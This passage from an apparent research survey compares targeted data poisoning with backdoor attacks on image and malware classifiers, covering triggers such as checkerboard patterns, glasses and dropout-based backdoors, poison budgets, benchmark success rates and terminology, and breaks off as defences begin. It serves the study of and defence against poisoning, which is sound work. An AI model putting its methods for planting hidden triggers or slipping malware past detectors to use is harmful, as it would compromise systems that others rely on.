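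The basic version was weak. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons (1%) and changes of up to 16 levels per pixel, it succeeded on 19.25% of triggered images when the trigger was always in the same corner. Souri and colleagues improved it step by step:

- Placing the trigger at random positions raised the success rate to 33.95%.
- Choosing as poisons the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most, raised it to 63.49%.
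- Retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while crafting the poisons raised it to 85.27%. Until then, the attacker had been optimising against a network trained on clean data, which is not the network the victim ends up with.

With 50 poisons (0.1%), the success rate fell to 24.71%. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images gave a success rate of 44% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. In these tests, the attacker knew the network's design. When the attacker crafted poisons on other designs, the average success rate was 53.6%.

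The two older clean-label methods scored about 4% under the same conditions. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because Saha and colleagues designed their method for fine-tuning, and Souri and colleagues had to fade the changes from Turner and colleagues' method to keep them within the 16 levels. Sleeper Agent works on only one source class at a time. It succeeded on almost all triggered images for some pairs of classes but on few for others. An object that fills the picture can also overpower the trigger.

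### Fewer poisons

For several years, backdoor attacks that kept the training labels correct had to poison more data and succeeded less often than attacks that changed the labels, a pattern that *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes in the field generally. *Narcissus* (2022) was one exception. It optimised the trigger on a surrogate model and needed to poison only 0.05% of the training set for the trigger to work on images of any class. The attacker had to know only some typical examples of the target class.

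The price has since fallen further. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, asked which faint pattern would stand out most from the natural variation in photographs, since every poison shares the pattern while everything else about the poisons varies. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how pixels vary together, the pattern $\delta$ should maximise

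$$\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

with each pixel's change limited to a fixed size. Two neighbouring pixels are enough to see the answer. Give each a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, since neighbours in a photograph usually look alike. Brightening both, $\delta = (1, 1)$, scores $2/1.9 \approx 1.05$. Brightening one and darkening the other, $\delta = (1, -1)$, scores $2/0.1 = 20$. The two changes are equally large, but photographs do the first all the time and the second hardly ever. Over a whole image, under Yang and colleagues' simplified model of how neighbouring pixels are related, the best brightness pattern is a checkerboard of alternating lighter and darker pixels.

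The attacker can design this trigger without a surrogate, optimisation or data, and needs images only from the attacker's class to make the poisons. On CIFAR-10, 20 correctly labelled poisons (0.04% of the training set), with changes of 10 levels per pixel, gave a success rate of 95.72%. Turner and colleagues had used more poisons, 75 mislabelled images, to reproduce BadNets, but with a different trigger. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues needed 520 poisons (0.4%) and changes of 16 levels per pixel to exceed a success rate of 83%.

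## What each attacker must know and control, and how the attacks compare in tests

The checkerboard attacker uses only twenty poisons among 50,000 images, but must also put the pattern on every image they want the model to misclassify. A targeted poisoning attacker never alters the target image, but must have it before the victim starts training.

### What each attack requires

Cinà and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the model, and the inputs the attacker wants misclassified. They note that earlier papers did not explicitly mention knowledge of those inputs, although some attacks require it. In their table of published attacks, feature collision, the polytope attacks, MetaPoison and gradient matching need this knowledge, but no backdoor attack does.

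| | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the test input** | The attacker needs the exact input, or something very close to it, before training | The attacker only needs to know what kind of input it will be |
| **Access to the input at test time** | None | Somebody has to add the trigger |
| **Control of labels** | Not necessary, but makes the attack trivial | Not necessary, but makes the attack much easier |
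| **Control of training** | Not necessary | Not necessary, but lets a dishonest contractor strengthen the backdoor |
| **Poison budget** | One poison if the victim trains only the last layer, often about 1% of the data if the victim trains from scratch | From a few dozen images to 10% of the data or more |
| **Reuse** | Only on the same input; a new target needs new poisons | On any number of inputs, until somebody removes the backdoor |
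| **Who else can set it off** | Anybody who submits the same input | Anybody who knows the trigger or uses it by accident |

According to Cinà and colleagues, researchers have tested backdoors in every training setting, including outsourced training, but have tested targeted poisoning only when the victim trains the model. This probably reflects researchers' interests more than the attack's limits, since a dishonest contractor could make a model misclassify one photograph by training on it with the wrong label.

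A share of poisoned data that looks small in a paper may still be hard to achieve. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. If an attacker poisoned 10% of one class in a dataset with a thousand equal classes, the poisons would make up 0.01% of the data. Sleeper Agent's ImageNet test used 0.05%, and Geiping and colleagues show successful gradient-matching poisons at 0.1%.

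The need to alter test inputs also affects how likely an attack is in a particular system. *FRAME* has the system's owner give separate scores, from 0 to 1, for an attacker's ability to change the training data and to manipulate inputs later. It then multiplies the scores for all the factors an attack requires. If the owner gives 0.5 for training data and 0.2 for inputs, an attack that needs both gets 0.1 before rescaling, while one that needs only the training data gets 0.5. Targeted poisoning is therefore rated as more likely, unless the owner also considers how likely the attacker is to have the exact target input in advance.

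### One known file, or any future file

Targeted poisoning suits, for example, an attacker who has finished a piece of malware and wants a particular company's malware filter to let it through. The filter will see the same file, byte for byte, so the attacker already has the exact target input and doesn't need to alter it later.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who submits altered copies of the target to a service such as VirusTotal, where antivirus programs mislabel them as harmless, and waits for developers to train on them. The poisons therefore have wrong labels, although the attacker doesn't write the labels. The attacker knows nothing about the detector's design, its features or the rest of its training data.

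In their main test, Yang and colleagues used 13 antivirus programs in place of the labelling service and tested eight detectors. The targets were 30 malicious files that the attacker wanted the detectors to accept and 30 harmless files that the attacker wanted them to block. With a poison budget of 0.06% of the data for each target, the trained detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the unaltered targets, and their performance on other files barely changed. On VirusTotal itself, altered harmless files drew enough malicious verdicts to pass the usual thresholds, but altering malware only reduced the number of malicious verdicts it drew. The live test therefore supports the attack that gets someone else's harmless program blocked more strongly than the attack that gets malware past a filter.

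This attacker's poisons target one specific file. If the attacker fixes a bug in the malware, the filter might not accept the changed file. To get another piece of malware accepted, the attacker must add new poisons and wait until the developers train again. If the poisons needed for each file simply add up, 60 files at 0.06% of the training data each would take 3.6%, which is much harder to place unnoticed.

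A person who plans to release new malware every week can't supply files that don't exist yet, so they need a backdoor. Shapira and Rosenberg (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, put a trigger into malware and poisoned the training data so that the classifier would accept files that carried it. They tested this on EMBER, a public dataset for training malware detectors. Detection of malware with the trigger fell from 99.23% to as low as 0%, depending on the amount of poisoning. (The word "instance" in the title suggests targeted poisoning, but it refers to individual files that contain the trigger, as opposed to whole malware families.)

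A backdoor attacker needs little effort to alter inputs at test time. Malware writers control their own files, so they can add the trigger before release, as long as the program still runs. For a stop sign, someone has to attach a sticker to the sign as the trigger.

A bigger problem for the backdoor attacker is that other criminals may learn the trigger. Their malware would then pass the filter too, and many missed infections may lead the filter's developers to investigate. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) describes a selective backdoor meant to avoid this. The classifier should call the attacker's own malware benign when it carries the trigger, but still flag other people's malware with the same trigger. The stated purpose is to make the backdoor harder to notice. An analyst who copied a suspected trigger onto ordinary malware would see the filter catch it as usual. The single-file attacker has less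 to worry about, because others can benefit from the poisoning only by distributing that same file.

### The 2021 benchmark

Early papers reported high success rates for both kinds of attack, but each tested its own method under its own conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the original tests for four attacks and changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision and Convex Polytope, are targeted poisoning. The other two, the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues, are backdoor attacks with correct labels. Each percentage below comes from 100 trials on CIFAR-10.

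| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser, with random crops and mirroring | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18, a widely used network, as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Feature extractor trained on different data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
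| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

The original tests were not comparable with one another. Convex Polytope used 5 poisons among 500 images and changed each pixel by up to 25.5 levels, while the hidden-trigger attack used 800 poisons among 50,000 images and a patch covering about 6% of the picture. Convex Polytope shows no change with ResNet-18 because its original test already used that network. The clean-label backdoor shows no change in the last row because its attacker had never known the victim's design.

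The drop in the second row matters most in practice, since almost everyone who trains an image classifier uses random crops and mirroring. Some of the poisons were also not clean in any useful sense. Feature collision had no hard limit on pixel changes, and one of its poisons was an unrecognisable image of a cat.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set common rules and added Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. The attacker may change each pixel of a poison by at most 8 levels out of 255. The tests use the same randomly drawn targets for every method, and backdoor attackers can use any patch of 5×5 pixels. In the transfer test, the victim takes a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and trains only a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. When training from scratch, the victim uses the full 50,000 images, including 500 poisons.

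| Attack | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown networks | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

(The paper's appendix gives lower transfer figures for four of the attacks, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision. The ranking at the top is the same.)

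Only gradient matching clearly worked when the victim's network was trained from scratch. Its 26% success rate is an average over three network designs. The rate was 45% on the design the attacker had used to make the poisons, and 25% and 8% on the other two. The remaining attacks may have had almost no effect, because with 100 trials per network, a success rate of 1% or 2% is hard to distinguish from ordinary error. A ResNet-18 trained without poisons in these experiments was about 95% accurate, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would give a random image any particular wrong label about 0.6% of the time.

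Results on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, were somewhat better for the attacker. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and gradient matching in 32%, but with only 25 trials each, the difference could easily be due to chance. When the victim trained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time on the network the attacker knew and about one time in ten on other networks.

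The share of poisoned data was a poor measure of the budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while scaling the original-style tests from 5 poisons among 500 images to 500 among 50,000. Success fell from 100% to 26% for Convex Polytope and rose from 6% to 92% for the clean-label backdoor, so either could have ranked first in a comparison at a single dataset size. In the transfer test, using 250 poisons instead of 25 greatly raised feature collision's success rate on the known network, to 93%, whereas neither backdoor exceeded 10% at any budget tested.

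The benchmark's rules put backdoors at a disadvantage, so its results don't show that targeted poisoning is stronger. The 8-level limit applies to the poison with its patch already on, so the clean-label backdoor attack has to train the network on a barely visible trigger. BadNets-style poisons, the most reliable kind of backdoor, break both this limit and the requirement for correct labels, and Schwarzschild and colleagues excluded them to compare clean-label methods fairly. They also scored both kinds of attack on one target per trial, so a backdoor got no credit for working on other inputs.

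The attacks have improved since then. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* reports an average success rate of 45.67% on the from-scratch benchmark when the attacker uses four surrogate models and matches both the direction and the length of the gradient. Matching the direction alone reached 33% with four surrogates. Among backdoor attacks, the checkerboard trigger reached 95.72% at 10 levels per pixel. Its tests followed different rules, but the result suggests that the poor results of 2021 came from the methods of the time rather than from a general weakness of clean-label backdoors.

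### Backdoors with changed labels

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested the kind of backdoor that the benchmark left out. It used 8,000 training images each from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes in the same format. It tested the backdoor on three older types of classifier: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

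When poisons made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data, the models gave the attacker's label to between 96.67% and 100% of triggered test images. Clean accuracy on the digits never fell by more than 1.15 percentage points. The largest drop on the clothes was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine with 20% poisons. The random forest had the best clean accuracy on both datasets and also the most reliable backdoor, which succeeded 100% of the time in five of six tests and 99.22% in the other.

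The attack was already close to its maximum at the lowest setting, which used 400 poisons, so we can't tell much from these results about how small a backdoor's budget can be. The study also doesn't compare backdoors with targeted poisoning. Its other attack gave random training images random wrong labels, which lowers overall accuracy without aiming at any input. At the 20% budget, this lowered logistic regression's accuracy on the digits by about 7 points. Nobody appears to have tested single-input poisoning and BadNets-style backdoors side by side under the same rules, and it isn't obvious what a fair budget for such a test would be.

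### Which inputs are hard to target

The benchmark's 26% for gradient matching is an average over random targets, so it could hide large differences between images. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026) measures those differences.

One test of gradient matching paired each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes with all nine wrong labels, using eight newly trained networks per pairing and a poisoning budget of 1%. The average success rate was 78.94%, well above the benchmark's figure, but this attacker knew the training data, the network's design and the training method. The attack succeeded on all eight networks in 58.67% of the pairings, and on fewer than 40% of the networks in 17.44% of the pairings.

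The study proposes several ways to predict the difficulty without running an attack. The simplest is to train honest networks many times and check how often they classify the target correctly along the way. With $M$ training runs of $N$ passes through the data each, the score is

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left\{f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t\right\}$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the network from run $m$ after $n$ passes, $y_t$ is the correct label, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the score came from 100 runs of 40 passes, or 4,000 checks per image. One photograph of a car scored 0.9988, which means that the networks got it wrong about five times out of 4,000, and attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time. Another car scored 0.6775, and attacks on it succeeded 90% of the time.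 A defender who doesn't know the correct label can use the share of checks that gave the most common answer instead.

For the main experiment, the researchers took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class and ran 72,000 attacks. Success was lower for the high-scoring images in every class. For planes, it was 47.28% for the high-scoring images and 93.83% for the low-scoring ones.

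Part of that gap would exist without the attack. Networks trained without poison usually misclassify the lowest-scoring images, and sometimes they already give the label the attacker wants. The researchers removed the 1,135 of 9,000 pairings where this happened from a later analysis. Their transfer-learning test better isolates the attack's effect, because it used only targets that every network trained without poison classified correctly at the end of training. In that test, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-scoring targets and 94.7% of the low-scoring ones. For feature collision, the rates were 1.2% and 28.4%.

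A larger budget helped little with difficult targets. In one test on ten high-scoring images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% of the data raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%. For ten low-scoring images, a budget of 0.25% was enough to reach 97.5%. An attacker who needs one specific input misclassified may therefore not succeed even with more poisons.

EPA gives one score per image, but some wrong labels are easier to induce than others. To predict this, the study takes an honest network with parameters $\theta$ and asks how large a single training step towards the attacker's label $a$ would have to be before the network gave that answer:

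$$\delta = \min\left\{\eta > 0 : f\left(x_t;\; \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(x_t, a)\right) = a\right\}$$

A smaller $\delta$ should mean an easier attack. For ships, the wrong label that was hardest to induce had an average $\delta$ of 0.119 and a success rate of 67%, while the easiest had an average of 0.085 and a success rate of 93%. $\delta$ ranked the hardest and easiest labels correctly for eight of the ten classes, but not for cats and horses. Another measure applies an existing theorem to the parameters after that step to calculate a lower bound on the share of poisons needed for training to settle at those parameters. On average, these bounds lay between 0.04% and 0.34% of the data, and they also ranked the hardest and easiest labels correctly for eight classes.

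The predictors work best at extreme values. Among 200 planes chosen at random, the correlation between EPA and gradient matching's success was −0.144, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for Bullseye Polytope, at −0.511. The ranking failed on TinyImageNet. In one test there, the attack succeeded on 65.6% of high-scoring targets and 25% of low-scoring ones, the reverse of what was predicted. The authors suspect that 500 training images per class are too few for the networks' outputs during training to be informative.

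The study leaves out backdoors because their difficulty depends mostly on the trigger and much less on the individual input. This gives the backdoor attacker an advantage, because they can try different triggers on a surrogate model and keep the best. In targeted poisoning, the attacker usually has a reason for choosing the target and has to accept it however hard it is to attack.

### Testing on the input used to make the poisons

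In most targeted poisoning experiments, the attacker designs the poisons around a photograph, and the researchers then test the model on that same photograph. Machine-learning experiments ordinarily keep test data separate from the data used to build a method. Cinà and colleagues object that reusing the photograph raises success rates and doesn't guarantee that the attack would still work if the input changed even slightly.

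Schwarzschild and colleagues found evidence for this in tests modeled on the original experiments, when they mirrored each target image after the attacker had made the poisons. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. Mirroring only roughly approximates taking a new photograph, but a person would hardly notice the difference.

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* calls the usual set-up "overly ideal" and tests it with photographs of real cars taken from all sides. When the attacker had one photograph, gradient matching worked mainly on views from similar angles. Adding more photographs helped, but mirroring, cropping or otherwise editing the one photograph to imitate other views didn't. With ten views of a car, a budget of 1% and changes of up to 16 levels per pixel, matching the gradient's direction fooled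 the victim on about 64% of unseen views, averaged over four network designs. Matching its length as well raised this to 83%. In a harder test with other objects, where background and lighting also changed, the success rate was 55% even though the attacker had 20 photographs.

The objection holds for the early experiments, but it doesn't show that targeted poisoning fails on physical objects. The attacker must be able to photograph the object from several sides, which is easy with their own car and harder with someone else's.

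The objection doesn't apply to some attackers. Cinà and colleagues themselves limit it to cases where the attacker doesn't know the exact test input. Someone who has the finished malware does know it, and so does someone who will later upload a particular document or picture. Light and camera angle don't change a file, so when Yang and colleagues tested their detectors on the original malware files, they reproduced the attack as it would happen. A similar test on a photograph of a stop sign would leave out the hardest part of that attack, which is making it work despite changes in light and camera angle.

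Cinà and colleagues note that most backdoor papers paste the trigger onto a digital image, so it reaches the model nearly unaltered, and only a few let lighting or camera position affect it. A backdoor attacker can compensate by making the trigger larger, though people are more likely to notice a larger trigger. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' original-style tests, enlarging the hidden-trigger attack's patch from 3×3 to 8×8 pixels raised its success rate from 20% to 69%.

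## Attacks that fall between the two definitions

Each attack compared so far clearly fits one of the two definitions. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried one attack of each kind on the same face-recognition system and called both backdoors.

### One face, or anyone in the right glasses

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a face recognition system to mistake one person for another, such as an employee who can open most doors in a building. The attacker knows nothing about the network or the training data, but can add some mislabelled photographs to that data. Chen and colleagues define a backdoor by a secret key and a function that turns the key into a set of inputs, all of which should get the attacker's label. They don't specify how large that set has to be.

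In one attack, the key is a single photograph of a face, and the attack targets that photograph and copies of it in which each pixel value is randomly changed by up to 5 levels out of 255. The researchers added five such copies, labelled as somebody else, to a training set of around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. In each of ten runs, the trained network gave the attacker's label to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on clean photographs was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

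This is targeted poisoning. The affected set is a tiny neighbourhood of one image that the attacker has before training, and only someone who can present that image can use the attack. Chen and colleagues meant the noise to represent differences between cameras, but a new photograph of the same person differs by far more than 5 levels per pixel, and they didn't test one. If the attack carried over to new photographs, the affected set would be all pictures of one person, and that person could use the attack just by appearing in front of the camera.

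In the other attack, the key is a pair of glasses. The poisons show many different people with the glasses pasted on, labelled as the person the attacker wants to impersonate. With 57 poisons, the model gave that label to about 90% of test faces wearing the glasses. The researchers then made the glasses faint in the poisons (20% glasses, 80% face) and pasted them on at full strength only at test time. With 57 poisons, purple sunglasses still worked on more than 90% of test faces, but large black-framed reading glasses worked on only 7.25%, probably because they cover less of the face. With 577 poisons, every pair they tried worked on more than 90%.

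They also tried real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles. To test the attack on each friend, they included the 20 photographs of the other four in the poisons. With sunglasses, 40 poisons gave a 100% success rate for two of the five friends, but the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. Reading glasses worked less well, though after 80 poisons at least one in five photographs of each friend succeeded. This attack is a backdoor because anyone can wear the glasses, including people whose faces the network has never seen.

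### A whole natural group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks on a group of ordinary inputs. The attacker picks a filter function $\mathcal{F}$, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everything else. With $f$ as the poisoned model, $f_0$ as the honest one and $y$ as the correct label, the target damage is

$$\Pr\left[f(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 1\right] - \Pr\left[f_0(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 1\right]$$

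The collateral damage is the same difference for inputs with $\mathcal{F}(x) = 0$, and the attacker wants it to stay near zero. A filter that selects only one input gives targeted poisoning, and a filter that selects every input gives an attack on overall accuracy. Filters between these extremes select inputs by their own properties.

The attacker takes data similar to the victim's, groups it into 100 clusters by the features a surrogate network assigns, and adds members of one cluster to the training set with a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned examples raised the error on one cluster by 74 percentage points when the victim retrained every layer of a pre-trained network. Across the five worst-hit clusters, the error rose by an average of 61.6 points, while the error on other images rose by about 1.3 points.

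These figures describe the clusters that suffered most, so they apply to an attacker who doesn't care which group is harmed. An attacker who targets a particular group may do less damage. In a dataset for predicting income, Jagielski and colleagues targeted Black women whose education ended with high school. Accuracy for this group fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attack used twice as many poisoned examples as the group had training examples. The attacker also needed to know the victim's network design to form the clusters behind the higher figures. When the attacker formed them with a different design, the damage on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 16 points.

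Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching to target 30 CIFAR-10 images at once. When the images came from the same cluster, the network misclassified 13.4% of them, compared with 7.2% when they were random images from one class. Both rates are far below those for single targets, but the difference suggests that a network learns one rule for a group of similar images more readily than a separate exception for each image.

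### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners can't be defended against this attack. Suppose that $n$ training examples with two possible labels come from $k$ groups that don't overlap. The learner is locally dependent, which means that it labels each group using only the training examples from that group, and it goes with the majority. The attacker finds the group with the fewest examples and adds a copy of each with the opposite label. The smallest of $k$ groups has at most $n/k$ examples, so the attack needs at most $n/k$ poisons. The group now has equal numbers of both labels, and nothing in the data reveals which half is genuine. (Strictly, this leaves the learner with a tie. One more poison may be needed to settle it in the attacker's favour.)

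With 1,000 examples and five groups, the limit is 200 poisons, but it can be much lower if the groups are uneven. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, it will contribute about 10 training examples and very rarely more than 20, so 20 poisons are nearly always enough.

The theorem guarantees only that an attack can succeed against the smallest group, which may not be the one the attacker cares about. It also assumes that the learner decides group by group. Nearest-neighbour classifiers do this, and Jagielski and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks do something similar. In their own experiments, however, no group fell to 0% accuracy, even when poisons outnumbered its clean examples two to one. Finally, the theorem covers only defences that run without human help, and a person with a few trusted examples from the group could tell clean data from poisoned data.

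When an attack targets a naturally occurring group of inputs, its poisoned examples must outweigh the group's clean examples during training. Single-input and backdoor attacks usually avoid this problem because the clean data contain neither the target input nor the trigger.

### Triggers that innocent people carry

*Securing AI Systems*, a 2025 guide by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu of the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists semantic attacks, whose trigger is part of what the picture shows. Its example is a model that outputs "car" whenever a bird and a human appear together. The guide separately lists physical attacks, whose trigger exists in the physical world and reaches the model through a sensor. An attack can be both semantic and physical, as the sunglasses attack was.

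People who know nothing of the attack can set off a trigger that is an everyday object, such as a pair of glasses. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by making the network react to one particular design, and none of the other glasses they tested produced the attacker's label. But the glasses are an ordinary commercial product, which they present as an advantage, so other customers will own the same pair. Unlike an artificial mark, which rarely turns up by accident, a common object may appear in the victim's own tests and expose the attack.

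Attacks based on colour are harder to classify. Jagielski and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that made CIFAR-10 models misclassify green cars. The attack was supposed to affect green cars in general, but the test used only a specific set of images. The results therefore don't show whether the model learned a general rule about green cars or memorised some pictures of them, which would be targeted poisoning with several targets. If the model did learn the general rule, this is a subpopulation attack, or a backdoor if the attacker is willing to paint a car green to trigger the misclassification.

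### Triggers computed for each input

A trigger needn't look the same twice. In what Kiribuchi and colleagues call a sample-specific attack, each poison carries a pattern made for that image. The trigger map might be

$$T(x) = x + g(x)$$

where $g$ is a program that reads the image and computes the pattern to add. The affected set is every image that has gone through $g$. To get in, a person needs the program, because a pattern copied from one image may do nothing on another. This is still a backdoor. The definition requires the attacker to fix the map before training, and allows the map's output to vary.

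However, it undermines a common way of telling backdoors from evasion. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review by Gao, Doan and colleagues, distinguishes them partly because evasion usually computes a change for each input, while a backdoor can use one trigger for all. A universal adversarial patch also breaks this distinction, because it is a single pattern that fools an honestly trained network on many inputs. Gao and colleagues say it could be seen as a "ghost" backdoor, since its effect resembles a backdoor's. It is still evasion, because nobody has tampered with the model.

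### A backdoor with nothing on the input

*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) moves the trigger from the input into the network. The attack uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training.

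The attacker controls training and picks one or more neurons. In some training steps, the attacker switches those neurons off and trains the network to output the attacker's label for any input. Dropout stays on in the finished model at a very low rate, such as 0.1%. With $N$ chosen neurons in one layer and a dropout rate of $R$, the chance that they all switch off on a given query is $R^N$. For one neuron at a rate of 0.1%, that is one query in a thousand.

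The reported success rate is close to 100%, but it counts an attack as successful if any of 5,000 repeated queries with the same input gets the attacker's label. The arithmetic is easy to check. After $q$ queries, the chance of at least one success should be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^q$$

which gives 39%, 78% and 92% for 500, 1,500 and 2,500 queries. Salem and colleagues measured about 46%, 80% and 92% on CIFAR-10. Counted per query, like an ordinary backdoor's success rate, the result would be around 0.1%. The formula breaks down for larger groups of neurons. With 50 neurons and a dropout rate of 10%, it predicts essentially no successes, yet the attack on a set of celebrity photographs still succeeded 15% of the time within 5,000 queries. Perhaps switching off some of the 50 was enough, or perhaps the heavier dropout simply caused ordinary mistakes.

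Neither definition covers this attack, because both assume that a trained model gives each input one label. Here the same photograph can get different labels a moment apart, and any user can set off the attack by chance with any input. Salem and colleagues also describe a stronger attacker who fixes the random seed (the number that determines which neurons switch off and when) and counts the queries. That attacker can predict which query will fail and either submit the chosen input then or let the next user's query fail. The query's position in the sequence works as a trigger, so this version is close to a backdoor. It isn't data poisoning, though, because the attacker changes the training procedure, not the dataset.

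### Every label at once

Most backdoors lead to one wrong label. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, let the attacker choose any of a model's labels at test time by changing the trigger. Planting a separate backdoor for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would ordinarily take a great many poisons, so they made the triggers share parts:

1. Run sample images from every class through a surrogate network and compress the features to 30 numbers.
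2. For each class, record whether its average on each number is above or below the average for all classes. This gives a code of 30 ones and zeros, and similar classes get similar codes.
3. Draw the code as a grid of black and white squares covering 3.8% of the image, and label the poison with the class that the code stands for.

A poison for one class therefore also helps the network learn the codes of similar classes. To test this, the researchers put a single poison in each of 100 classes and varied the number in the other 900. As that number grew, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. A developer who checks only the images of a sensitive class can thus miss most of the poisons that endanger it.

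Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, replaced the grid with faint noise over the whole image. They trained a second network to produce the noise for all classes together, using a graph that links classes with similar codes. The table gives average success across the 1,000 classes, on the same victim network design.

| Poisons | Unrelated grid for each class | Grid with shared code | Shared code blended over the image | Faint noise |
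|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 0.1% | 80.1% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 2.1% | 95.5% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 100% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 93.8% |

Sharing parts helps most when poisons are scarce. With 8,000 poisons, unrelated grids did better because 30 squares were too few to keep all the codes distinct. The shared code also worked on larger models, but less well than the claim of control over "up to 6000 classes" suggests. With 12,000 poisons, it succeeded 91.75% of the time on 4,000 classes and 47.31% on 6,000.

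Lin and colleagues compare their noise only with the blended version, the weaker of Schneider and colleagues' two triggers. The visible grid did better at all three budgets. Lin and colleagues' abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.3% at poison rates as low as 0.16%, but their main results give 72.0% at that rate. Some of the effect may also be evasion rather than a backdoor, because they design the noise to fool a network trained on clean data, as one would to make a universal adversarial patch. At the lowest budget, the noise worked 79.35% of the time on a larger network of the same family, but only 5.10% on a vision transformer, which has a very different design. Evasion tends to carry over between similar networks, so this pattern is consistent with evasion causing part of the effect. Success rises with the number of poisons, so poisoning clearly contributes too. Testing the same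 noise on an unpoisoned network would show how much evasion achieves without poisoning.

With a universal backdoor, anyone who knows the codes can make the model assign any label to any image. Each code is an ordinary trigger with its own label, so a universal backdoor is a set of backdoors that share poisoned training data. Gu and colleagues' definition already allows for this, since it lets the attacker's label vary with the input.

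### The meanings of "targeted"

Chen and colleagues call their backdoors "targeted" in their paper's title because the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives and leaves overall performance intact. Jagielski and colleagues use the word for attacks on a small set of known inputs. An "untargeted backdoor" makes sense under the first definition, and *CUBA* (2025) builds one with a trigger that causes random mistakes within a range of classes the attacker sets. The phrase would be puzzling under the second definition, because no backdoor attacker has a list of inputs to attack.

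Some authors classify backdoors as targeted poisoning. Kiribuchi and colleagues call them a specialised subset because they affect only specific inputs, but note that many people treat them separately. This classification fits a definition based on any property of an input, but it obscures whether the attacker must know the input in advance and whether someone has to alter it later. *Fragile Giants*, a 2024 paper on subpopulation attacks, gives backdoors as a prominent example of targeted attacks, then says in the same section that a targeted attacker knows the precise set of target samples, which a backdoor attacker doesn't.

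Gao and colleagues instead describe conventional poisoning as untargeted, because it lowers accuracy regardless of which classes are affected, and contrast it with backdoors, which usually make the model output a label the attacker chose. This usage leaves out more than the others. An attack that makes a model misread one unaltered photograph is neither a general loss of accuracy nor a response to a trigger, so it has no name. A developer who relied on this contrast might test overall accuracy and search for triggers, but never consider that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify a single file.

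Using "targeted" to describe only the label loses less information, if the author also says which inputs are affected. "A backdoor with a chosen label" and "targeted poisoning with any wrong label" are clumsier than "targeted attack", but readers can tell from them what the attacker needs to know and who can set off the attack.

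## Defences that look for a trigger or its traces

Both attacks leave clean accuracy nearly intact, so a defender has to look for other evidence of tampering. Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences into six families:

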